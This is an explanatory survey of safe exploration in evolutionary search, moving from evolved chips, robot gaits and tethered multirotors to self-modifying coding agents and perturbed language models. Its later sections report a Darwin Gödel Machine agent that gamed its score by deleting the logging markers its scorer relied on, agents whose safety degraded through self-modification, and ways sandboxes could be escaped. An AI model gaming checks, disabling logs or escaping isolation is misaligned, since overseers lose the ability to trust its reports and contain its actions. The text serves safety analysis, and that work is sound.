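Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits, which configured 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells. A desktop computer loaded each one onto the real chip and tested it for five seconds. The search ran for 5,000 generations of 50 candidates, making about 250,000 evaluations in two to three weeks. None of the random circuits in the first generation could do the task at all, but the final circuit appeared to do it perfectly.

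Thompson needed no safe seeds, constraints or checks because no configuration of the cells can damage this chip. For example, a candidate can't connect two outputs together, since every internal connection carries signals in only one direction. The search can therefore meet the zero-failure standard with ordinary mutation and crossover.

The argument from the wiring is much stronger evidence than a count of trials, because it covers all 2^1800 configurations, including those nobody has tried. Even 250,000 evaluations without damage would be compatible with a true damage rate of up to about one in 83,000.

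It also doesn't require anyone to understand the circuits. The final circuit used the chip's logic cells in ways a digital designer would avoid. Some cells affected the circuit's performance even though they had no wired path to the output, and Thompson suggests they acted through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. A filter that simulated each candidate as a digital circuit could have misjudged this behaviour.

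The protection covers only the chip. In the experiment, the output went to measuring instruments, but if it had controlled a motor, a configuration harmless to the chip could still have caused a collision. Garvie (2020) mentions a later chip that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory made exclusively for evolving circuits. Designing hardware for this purpose gives engineers a chance to rule out harmful configurations from the start.

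### Restricting a robot's movements

Robots have moving parts and can fall, so it is harder to exclude every harmful candidate, but engineers can still exclude some. Howard and Elfes (2019), in *A Staged Approach to Evolving Real-world UAV Controllers*, describe an earlier project that evolved only the height and yaw control of a miniature helicopter so that poor controllers wouldn't damage it. Another project used a blimp, which moves slowly enough to recover easily from a dangerous state. Such choices reduce the risk by simplifying the problem, so the results may not apply to a machine that moves fast in every direction.

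In *Evolving Gaits for Physical Robots with the HyperNEAT Generative Encoding* (2013), Lee, Yosinski and colleagues limited the range of each joint on a four-legged robot called QuadraTot so that parts of its body couldn't collide. The joint along the robot's midline, for instance, could turn only 28 degrees in either direction. The software scaled every neural network's output to these ranges, so even a random network could command only permitted angles. Another rule blocked combinations of joint positions that would put extreme torque on a leg.

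These restrictions are similar to repair with a known boundary, since the software corrects a command before the robot carries it out. They prevent collisions between body parts because the robot's shape is known in advance. They don't fully protect the motors, because the load on a motor also depends on the robot's weight, its speed and the floor.

### Motors that switch themselves off

Each of QuadraTot's motors protected itself by switching off if its current, temperature or torque became too high, or if it moved out of range. In 2011, Yosinski and colleagues evolved gaits directly on the robot, with 9 candidates per generation for 20 generations, or 180 evaluations per run. Lee and colleagues report that evolved gaits caused many shutdowns because they forced the motors to exert too much torque.

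Whether those evaluations count as unsafe depends on the safety threshold. Lee and colleagues report no violations if the threshold is a broken motor. If it is the motor's own limit, there were many, but they don't give the number. The same gait could also shut down a motor in one trial and not in the next. This added a lot of noise to the fitness scores, which makes it harder for selection to identify good gaits.

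The fastest gait evolved on the robot reached 9.7 cm/s. Lee and colleagues then evolved the same type of controller in a simulator, with 40,000 evaluations per run, and transferred the best gait from each of 20 runs to the robot. The fastest of these reached 14.5 cm/s. When they limited simulated runs to 180 evaluations, the average speed was 7.9 cm/s, so the larger number of evaluations probably explains most of the improvement.

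The fitness function was also meant to protect the motors. If a gait made the motors reverse direction more than 1.67 times per second for each leg, the algorithm reduced the distance that counted towards fitness. At three reversals per second, only about a quarter of the distance counted. Evolved gaits soon stayed below the limit.

Even so, most of the gaits transferred poorly to the robot, largely because the motors were too weak and shut down, or because of other differences between simulation and reality. The simulator didn't model the motors or their shutdowns, so selection could discourage overloads only through the rough measure of how often the motors changed direction. Evolving in simulation reduced the number of physical trials but didn't make each one reliably safe.

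Other teams have evolved gaits on real robots. Hornby, Takamura and colleagues (2005), in *Autonomous Evolution of Dynamic Gaits With Two Quadruped Robots*, ran the algorithm on board two Sony robots, which scored each gait with their own sensors and without help from the experimenter. The fastest gait covered more than 10 metres per minute. Zykov, Bongard and Lipson (2004), in *Evolving Dynamic Gaits on a Physical Robot*, ran the same kind of search on a robot driven by compressed air. These experiments show that direct evolution on legged robots is practical, but a fast final gait is not evidence that the earlier candidates were safe.

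### A tethered multirotor

Flying robots are a harder test because a bad controller can crash one within a second or two. Howard built a testbed that evolves controllers directly on small multirotor aircraft, and Howard and Elfes used it to compare two ways of restraining the aircraft. Each candidate is a set of 18 numbers that determine how strongly the controller reacts to errors in position, height and angle. A full flight lasts 60 seconds, with a fan blowing wind at about 5 m/s.

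Foam matting covers the floor, and two nylon wires tie the aircraft to it. Software monitors each flight and ends it early under any of several conditions, including these:

- The aircraft rotates faster than 250 degrees per second.
- It moves sideways faster than 50 cm/s, or up or down faster than 25 cm/s.
- It draws more than 20 amps.
- It fails to take off within five seconds.
- It pulls on the tether.

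The last rule exists partly because a controller could otherwise gain fitness by using the tether to balance. Candidates are evaluated with protective equipment in place, so they can evolve to depend on it.

A controller whose flight ends early keeps only the fitness it had accumulated by then, so selection favours controllers that stay within the limits. But the search starts with random controllers rather than safe seeds. It tries them until 20 have kept the aircraft in the air for at least 0.2 seconds, which is a very weak test of safety.

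Howard and Elfes ran ten experiments with each of two tethering methods. When the tether stayed short throughout, the population took an average of 45.6 generations to reach the point where all 20 controllers could complete the course three times. When they switched to a longer tether partway through, this took an average of 32.5 generations. The experiments tested about 15,600 offspring in total, many of them more than once.

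They report no damage to the aircraft and say the testbed can run for over a week without human intervention, which would be difficult if crashes often disabled the aircraft. They don't report how many flights the monitor cut short, so readers can't calculate how often candidates broke the limits.

A further experiment varied the settings for height control around the best values found. It took about 6,000 flights, including some with settings that caused overshoots and ended the trial. Few engineers would deliberately test such settings on an unrestrained aircraft. The guard rails made it possible to map where the controller fails as well as where it works.

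### Moving to a longer tether

The short tether was 22 cm long, the greatest length that still prevented the aircraft from flipping over. It also kept the aircraft near the floor, where air pushed down by the rotors produces extra lift. According to a standard formula that Howard and Elfes use, a rotor gets about 7% more thrust for the same power at one radius above the ground, but only about 1.6% more at two radii.

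Some controllers evolved on the short tether flew worse without it, so Howard and Elfes tested the best controller from each experiment on a new course with a longer tether. Five of the ten controllers from the short-tether experiments struggled, often oscillating until the monitor ended the flight. All ten controllers from the two-stage method coped, with an average fitness of 91,840, compared with 69,811 for the short-tether controllers. A restraint that prevents damage during the search can therefore leave a controller unprepared to operate without it.

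The two-stage method starts on the short tether and runs until one controller has completed the course three times. It then fills a new population with altered copies of that controller and continues on a 62 cm tether. This resembles Curr-ES, which enlarges a policy's verified region step by step in a simulator, but the two-stage method requires much weaker evidence before moving to the longer tether. Three successful flights are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 63%.

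The copies could also be much worse than the original, because the method changes each of the 18 numbers by up to 25% of its range. The longer tether still keeps the aircraft away from the fan, but it no longer guarantees that the aircraft can't flip. Safety in the second stage therefore depends mainly on the padding and the cut-offs. A more cautious version could lengthen the tether gradually, as Howard and Elfes suggest, and require more successful flights at each length.

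### A map of gaits made in a simulator

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a method that needed far fewer physical trials. It helps a damaged robot find a new way to move, for example when a six-legged robot has lost a leg. Before the robot goes into use, evolution in a simulator produces a large collection of gaits for it to choose from later.

The collection is organised as a map. Six numbers describe each gait, one for the share of time that each leg spends on the ground. The map divides each number into five levels, which gives 15,625 possible types of gait. An evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites fills it as follows:

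1. Generate some random gaits, simulate them and store each one under its type.
2. Pick a stored gait at random and mutate a copy. Each gait has 36 adjustable parameters.
3. Simulate the mutant to find its speed and type.
4. Store the mutant if its place on the map is empty or if it is faster than the gait already there.
5. Return to step 2.

After 40 million simulated evaluations, which took about two weeks on one computer, a map contained about 13,000 gaits. These included both slow and fast ones, because each gait competed only with others of its own type. This variety helps after damage, when the best remaining gait may be one that hardly uses the broken leg.

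The physical robot first tries the gait with the highest simulated speed. A Gaussian process then models the difference between real and simulated speeds, on the assumption that similar types of gait will have similar errors. With one trial and no noise, the new prediction for another gait is

simulated speed + similarity × (measured speed − simulated speed of the tested gait)

Suppose a map has only three gaits. A robot with a damaged leg tries gait A, which should reach 0.30 m/s but reaches only 0.05.

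| Gait | Simulated speed (m/s) | Similarity to A | New prediction (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

One bad trial is enough to rule out gait B without testing it. The algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty when it chooses the next trial, which also favours C because the model has no trial data relevant to it. If C reaches 0.19 m/s, the search stops, because that is more than 90% of the best speed now predicted for any gait.

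### How few physical trials were needed

Cully and colleagues tested the method on a real six-legged robot with 18 motors. They ran 40 experiments in each of six conditions: no damage, four kinds of leg damage and a makeshift repair. The robot needed a median of 3 trials when undamaged and 8 when damaged. In 90% of the experiments with damage, it needed between 3 and 16 trials.

With the four kinds of damage, the new gaits reached median speeds between 0.17 and 0.24 m/s, compared with about 0.04 m/s for a standard hand-designed gait. The method also worked on a robotic arm with 14 different faults, where it usually needed less than 30 seconds to find a way to drop a ball into a bin.

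Without the map, Bayesian optimisation applied directly to the 36 gait parameters didn't find working gaits. Nitschke and Raw (2021), in *Evolving Gaits for Damage Control in a Hexapod Robot*, later applied the map-based method to leg failures, using maps of two sizes. They found that map size was critical to how well the robot adapted, and they checked evolved controllers on a physical robot.

Running fewer trials gives the robot fewer chances to break. If each trial had a 1% chance of breaking it, the total risk would be about 8% over eight trials and 84% over the 180 trials in one QuadraTot run. This comparison assumes that the trials are equally dangerous, which may not be true.

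Cully and colleagues chose trials for speed and information and used no separate safety function. The first trial uses the fastest gait on the map, which could put a heavy load on a weakened leg. Later trials may use very different gaits, so one safe trial doesn't mean the next will be safe. The simulator also models an intact robot, so its predictions are least reliable just after damage, when the robot relies on them.

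One could store a simulated safety margin for each gait and exclude gaits whose margin is too small. The robot could then update the margins after each trial, as it does the speeds. This might prevent some bad trials, but the robot would still choose its first gait using margins calculated for an undamaged robot.

A person could also inspect a controller before it runs. Automation Magazine's *Inspired from nature robots can now learn to swarm on the go* describes a robot swarm that runs its automatic design process on the robots' own computers and reaches high performance within 15 minutes. Simon Jones of the University of Bristol, who led the work, says that the swarm's human-readable controllers let engineers verify designs before deployment. Inspecting every candidate during a search would be harder, since 1,000 controllers would take almost 17 hours to read at one minute each.

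### Engines and industrial processes

Engineers also use evolutionary search to tune machines and processes by experiment. In their 2021 survey, Kim and colleagues describe the evaluations in this work as physical, chemical or biological experiments that use materials, machine time and operators' labour. They put the typical limit at between ten and a few thousand evaluations, far fewer than Thompson's chip allowed.

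A tether or a padded floor can limit the harm once a robot starts to fail, but there is no obvious equivalent for an engine that overheats internally. Kaji's engine experiments, which led to violation avoidance, are an example of this problem.

An automatic cut-off can help if damage develops more slowly than the sensors and controls react. Howard's multirotor measures its angles 250 times per second, so the monitor can detect a dangerous rotation within a few thousandths of a second. Some chemical processes keep generating heat after an operator shuts off the supply, so a cut-off would have to trigger well below the dangerous level, or the search would have to predict danger before the trial.

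### How much damage goes unreported

The table lists the physical trials and what the researchers report about harm. The multirotor count excludes repeat flights and the random controllers tried at the start.

| Experiment | Candidates tried on hardware | Main protection | Reported harm or warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's circuit | About 250,000 | No configuration can damage the chip | None possible to the chip |
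| QuadraTot, gaits evolved on the robot | 180 per run | Motors that switch off when overloaded | Frequent shutdowns, no total given |
| QuadraTot, gaits evolved in a simulator | 20 final gaits | Joint and torque limits, motor shutdowns | Many gaits hampered by shutdowns |
| Howard and Elfes's multirotor | About 15,600 | Tether, padding, automatic cut-offs | No damage reported, no total for cut-offs |
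| Cully and colleagues' six-legged robot | Median of 3 if undamaged, 8 if damaged | Few trials, chosen from a simulated map | Results focus on speed, time and number of trials |

These trials were real but involved very few machines. Thousands of flights on a handful of aircraft in one padded enclosure can't show how often the same search would damage a different aircraft elsewhere. The range of tasks is also narrow. Jelisavcic, de Carlo and colleagues note in *Real-World Evolution of Robot Morphologies* that evolution on real robots has been almost entirely limited to controllers. Evolving the body as well could introduce failures that these experiments never tested, such as a design that breaks under its own weight.

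Published work probably also understates the damage. Lehman notes that experimenters build guard rails separately for each robot or task, and that failures such as a damaged robot are unlikely to seem scientifically important enough to publish. Similarly, Lehman notes that researchers often correct badly designed fitness functions before the experiment they report. If a robot breaks during this preliminary work, the researchers may repair it, add a restraint and start again.

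Robots "break, all the time," wrote MacIver (2011) in *Robots That Evolve Like Animals Are Tough and Smart—Like Animals*, adding that people in robotics prefer not to highlight this. MacIver's own robotic fish was being repaired again after several of its thin fin rays had broken. This is one researcher's account of research robots in general, so it doesn't show how many breakages evolutionary search causes. It is still a reason not to assume that no damage occurred when a paper doesn't mention any.

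Researchers could improve the evidence with little extra work. Howard's monitor already detects when a flight breaks a limit, so software could log each event and the candidate responsible. Researchers could also report repairs and replaced parts, including those from preliminary tests. Lehman suggests adding hazards to simulated benchmarks too, for example by putting deep holes or fragile objects in a maze that robots must learn to navigate.

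## Evolution of programs and language models in isolated environments

A program is easier to test safely than a robot because it can run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps it away from other files, machines and networks, and that can be deleted afterwards. Systems that evolve programs rely mainly on this protection and put few limits on what the programs may contain.

Current systems for evolving programs replace random mutation with a large language model, an AI system trained to write text and code. The model reads existing programs and proposes changes, and a scoring program selects among the results.

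### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google DeepMind that evolves programs. The user supplies a complete starting program, marks the blocks of code that may change, and writes a function that scores each new version. The system then repeatedly changes the marked blocks and scores the results.

1. Sampling. The system draws a parent program and a few others from a database of earlier programs.
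2. Prompt. It puts these programs, their scores and the user's instructions into a request to the language model.
3. Variation. The model replies with a list of edits, each giving some lines to find and the lines that should replace them.
4. Evaluation. The system applies the edits, runs the new program and scores it.
5. Storage. The program and its scores go into the database. The database works partly like MAP-Elites, the algorithm behind the six-legged robot's map of gaits, so it keeps varied programs as well as high-scoring ones.

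AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method. It also improved the way Google schedules jobs in its data centres.

Any harm happens in step 4, as with every other algorithm in this field. The user can set an easy first test to remove faulty programs, but that test also runs the program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applied AlphaEvolve to encryption code. Only correct programs with high scores return to the database, but here too the system has to compile and run a program to find out whether it is correct.

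A fault in matrix multiplication code usually wastes only computing time. AlphaEvolve also needs automatic scoring, so Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments, which keeps most physical dangers out of the search. But the user writes the scoring function, and nothing in the evolutionary cycle prevents that function from running each program on a live server.

### Why these systems don't constrain the proposals

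The Lipschitz rule certifies new candidates that are close to safe ones, so it needs a useful measure of distance. Programs don't have an obvious one. For example, if a program deletes the folder "results/old" when it finishes, an edit that removes the last three letters of the path makes it delete all the results. A three-character change elsewhere can be harmless, and AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines.

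The marked blocks restrict where AlphaEvolve may edit the code, but not what the new code does when it runs.

Programs have an advantage over controllers with thousands of numerical weights because a person or another program can read them before they run. A filter could reject any candidate that contains a command for deleting files. However, no method can decide correctly for every program whether it will ever do a particular harmful thing. This follows from a proof about the halting problem, which showed that no general method can decide whether a program will finish.

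A filter can still be safe if it rejects everything it can't verify. For a mathematical search, the designer could allow only arithmetic and a few other operations, and the search might lose very little. The same restriction would prevent the evolution of a program that must edit files and run commands.

A more general alternative is to let the model propose almost any program and limit the consequences of running it. Isolation restricts what the program can reach, a time limit stops it if it runs too long, and a log lets people check later what it did. These measures resemble the tethers and cut-offs that protect evolved robots, and they don't require a safe seed or a safety function.

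### Who provides the isolation

Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026. According to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026), the scoring function runs on the customer's own equipment, which could be a laptop or a supercomputer. Google's service generates the programs and the customer runs them, so how well they are isolated depends largely on the customer.

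Methods for isolating candidate programs vary widely. Google's introductory tutorial runs each candidate on the user's machine in a sandbox based on exec, Python's function for running code stored as text. exec alone lets that code do anything the surrounding program can do, so the protection depends on what else the sandbox blocks. For larger jobs, Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve for HPC use cases* describes running each evaluation as a temporary, isolated job on a virtual machine. A separate Google Cloud product for running untrusted code withholds the host program's credentials and blocks outgoing network connections by default.

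Other teams can also build such systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Anyone who runs it must also set up the isolated environment.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolve coding agents, programs that let a language model read files, write code and run commands. Each agent produces the next one by editing its own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice and test each change instead, so new code runs before it has been checked.

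The search starts with one agent and repeats this cycle:

1. It chooses a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents go on to a total of 200.
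5. If the child works and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

Unreviewed code can run in both step 3 and step 4, because the first agent already has a tool for running commands. One search produces 80 children. If they all pass the first 10 tasks, they make at least 4,800 attempts in total and can run commands during each one.

On SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real software projects, the share of solved tasks rose from 20% to 50%. The language model stayed the same, so the gain came from changes to the code around it.

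### Its safeguards and a gamed score

Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox with strict limits on time and computing resources. The agents had limited network access and couldn't change the host computer. The researchers monitored the agents' performance and code changes, and the archive recorded which agent produced which change. No person had to approve a change before the system tested it.

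They report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. Their safety discussion omits how many actions the sandbox blocked and how many runs reached the time limit, so it is hard to tell how much the safeguards prevented. Even if the monitoring would have caught every harmful agent and the 80 agents were independent, finding none would be compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 27.

One agent cheated on its score in a separate experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues used the search to fix a fault in the language model. The model sometimes made up results for software tests it had not run. An agent could earn up to one point for avoiding made-up results and, once it avoided them, up to one more for using real tools in every call to the model.

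The agent's code added special markers to the record whenever it really used a tool. The scorer detected invented tool calls by checking whether the model had imitated these markers in its own text. Agent 114 removed the code that added the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model then had no markers to imitate, so the scorer detected no invented calls and gave the agent a perfect score of 2. Agent 96, which had partly solved the real problem, scored only 1.67.

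The scoring code was hidden from the agents in this experiment. Zhang and colleagues say that the agents cheated more often when they could see it.

| Finding | Harm during the search, or a wrong objective? |
|---|---|
| Sandboxes, time limits and limited network access | Harm during the search |
| No harmful or malicious behaviour found | Harm during the search |
| Agent 114 removed the markers | Wrong objective |
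| More cheating when agents could see the scoring code | Wrong objective |
| Warning that selecting only for benchmark scores could introduce vulnerabilities | Wrong objective, with possible harm when someone uses the agent |

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes a similar problem with objectives. Experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. An invalid solution to a mathematical problem wastes the experts' time but doesn't hurt anyone.

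Agent 114 caused no outside harm either, but its change matters for safe exploration because it disabled part of a log. If a safety monitor depended on records that the agent's own code writes, the same edit could hide a dangerous action. The sandbox should therefore keep its own log where the agent can't change it.

### Successors that can change more of themselves

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents can't edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a later system that makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too. This gives designers fewer fixed parts in which to put limits and logs, but it does not weaken the isolation if those are outside the editable code.

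The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists two more successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure based on all of an agent's descendants. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task. An agent that immediately uses a new tool has no separate trial period, so a sandbox used only for testing would not protect the system the agent is working on.

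### Perturbed copies of a language model

An evolution strategy can also change a language model itself, by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its responses. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, did this with models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Each step makes 30 perturbed models by adding Gaussian noise to every weight, has each of them answer training questions, and scores the answers. The weights θ then become

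θ + (α/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N)

where N is 30 and α sets the size of the update. The list ε₁ holds the random numbers for the first perturbed model, before the algorithm multiplies them by the step size σ. Z₁ is that model's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average of the 30.

On an arithmetic puzzle, the method raised the accuracy of one model with 7 billion weights from 31.2% to 66.8%, compared with about 55% for the best reinforcement learning method tested.

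For safe exploration, the 30 perturbed models at each step matter as much as the updated one. In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give short answers, with noise scale σ = 0.001 and learning rate α = 0.0005. The noise changes a typical weight by about 0.001, while the update changes it by about 0.0005/√30, or 0.00009. Each perturbed model is therefore about 11 times as far from the current model as the updated model is. Over 1,000 steps the algorithm runs 30,000 perturbed models, and safety tests on the updated models wouldn't cover any of them.

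Qiu and colleagues focused on accuracy, reward and how far the final model's answers drift from the original's. They also looked for reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. Models trained with reinforcement learning sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, but those trained with the evolution strategy did not. This result concerns how models respond to a flawed objective and doesn't show how often the perturbed models gave unsafe answers.

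The proposed explanation is that an evolution strategy improves the average score of many models with similar weights, so a trick that works for only one exact set of weights gains little. The same effect could favour models that stay safe when their weights are perturbed, but only if the score penalises unsafe answers, which a score based on length does not do.

Chen and colleagues tested their barrier method on a language model and found that none of the perturbed policies they checked were unsafe. However, they tuned only eight parameters, so this is only very indirect evidence about adding noise to billions of weights.

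In the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, an unsafe answer would probably have done no harm, because a program scored the answers. The risk would be greater if the perturbed models answered the public or could run commands.

### Loss of safety during self-modification

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how safety changes as agents modify themselves. None of the methods they tested is a population-based evolutionary algorithm, but like those algorithms, the methods keep changes that seem to improve performance.

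In one test, a coding agent wrote itself advice based on its earlier attempts at software tasks. In another, Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching set of options, improved the sequence of steps that a group of agents followed. Shao and colleagues then asked the agents to write harmful code.

| What changed | Refused, before | Refused, after | Produced harmful code, before | Produced harmful code, after |
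|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored advice, after three rounds | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Sequence of steps, after 20 rounds | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The new sequence of steps, which looked harmless, generated three answers and combined them. But the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which could also be the most harmful.

In other tests, safety declined gradually over 200 steps when models trained on tasks they had generated themselves. A simulated customer service agent stayed about as safe as before until its safety collapsed at round 60 of 100. In the preceding ten rounds it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. Shao and colleagues tested this agent every ten rounds, so regular testing could miss several rounds of unsafe behaviour.

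Running these experiments in sandboxes didn't prevent the decline in the agents' safety. A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but it doesn't make the agent more likely to refuse a harmful request. An agent can therefore complete its search without hurting anyone and still be less safe at the end than at the start.

Dong and colleagues describe a possible remedy in general terms. A rule accepts or rejects each proposed update, and the system returns to its previous state after a rejection. Such a rule could require the agent to refuse at least as many harmful requests as before. This would stop a bad change from spreading, but if the rule depends on a trial of the updated agent, the trial still has to be run somewhere safe. Designers can also restrict which updates the system may propose.

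### Where isolation can fail

Isolation is strongest when a program needs nothing from outside. A program that searches for a mathematical object can run without a network connection, and its evaluator only needs to return a score. In a properly built sandbox, this is nearly as safe as evolving configurations on Thompson's chip, which no configuration could damage.

Coding agents need more access to outside systems than simpler programs do. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents used language models that companies provide over the internet, so messages had to pass in and out of the sandbox. Any such connection could allow harm. AlphaEvolve usually includes the results of earlier programs in its prompts, so text that a program prints inside the sandbox can also influence the language model outside it.

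Small weaknesses in a sandbox matter more when there are many trials. If an agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping on each task, the chance of at least one escape in 4,800 attempts would be about 38%. Selection could also raise the escape rate. If the answers to a test were available on another computer, an agent that reached them would score well and have more descendants. The multirotor controllers could have gained fitness in a similar way, by leaning on their tether.

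In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had reached outside systems during testing or training. These incidents show that isolation can fail with capable agents, though they did not involve evolutionary search.

Reports like these, and the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, each describe a single system, mostly in the words of its developers. They can show that a failure is possible and sometimes how it happened, but not how often isolation fails. Estimating that rate would require knowing how many comparable runs had no failure, with some assurance that the developers would have noticed one. The reports also can't show whether evolutionary search makes an escape more likely than other kinds of training do, because nobody ran both in the same sandbox with the same model.
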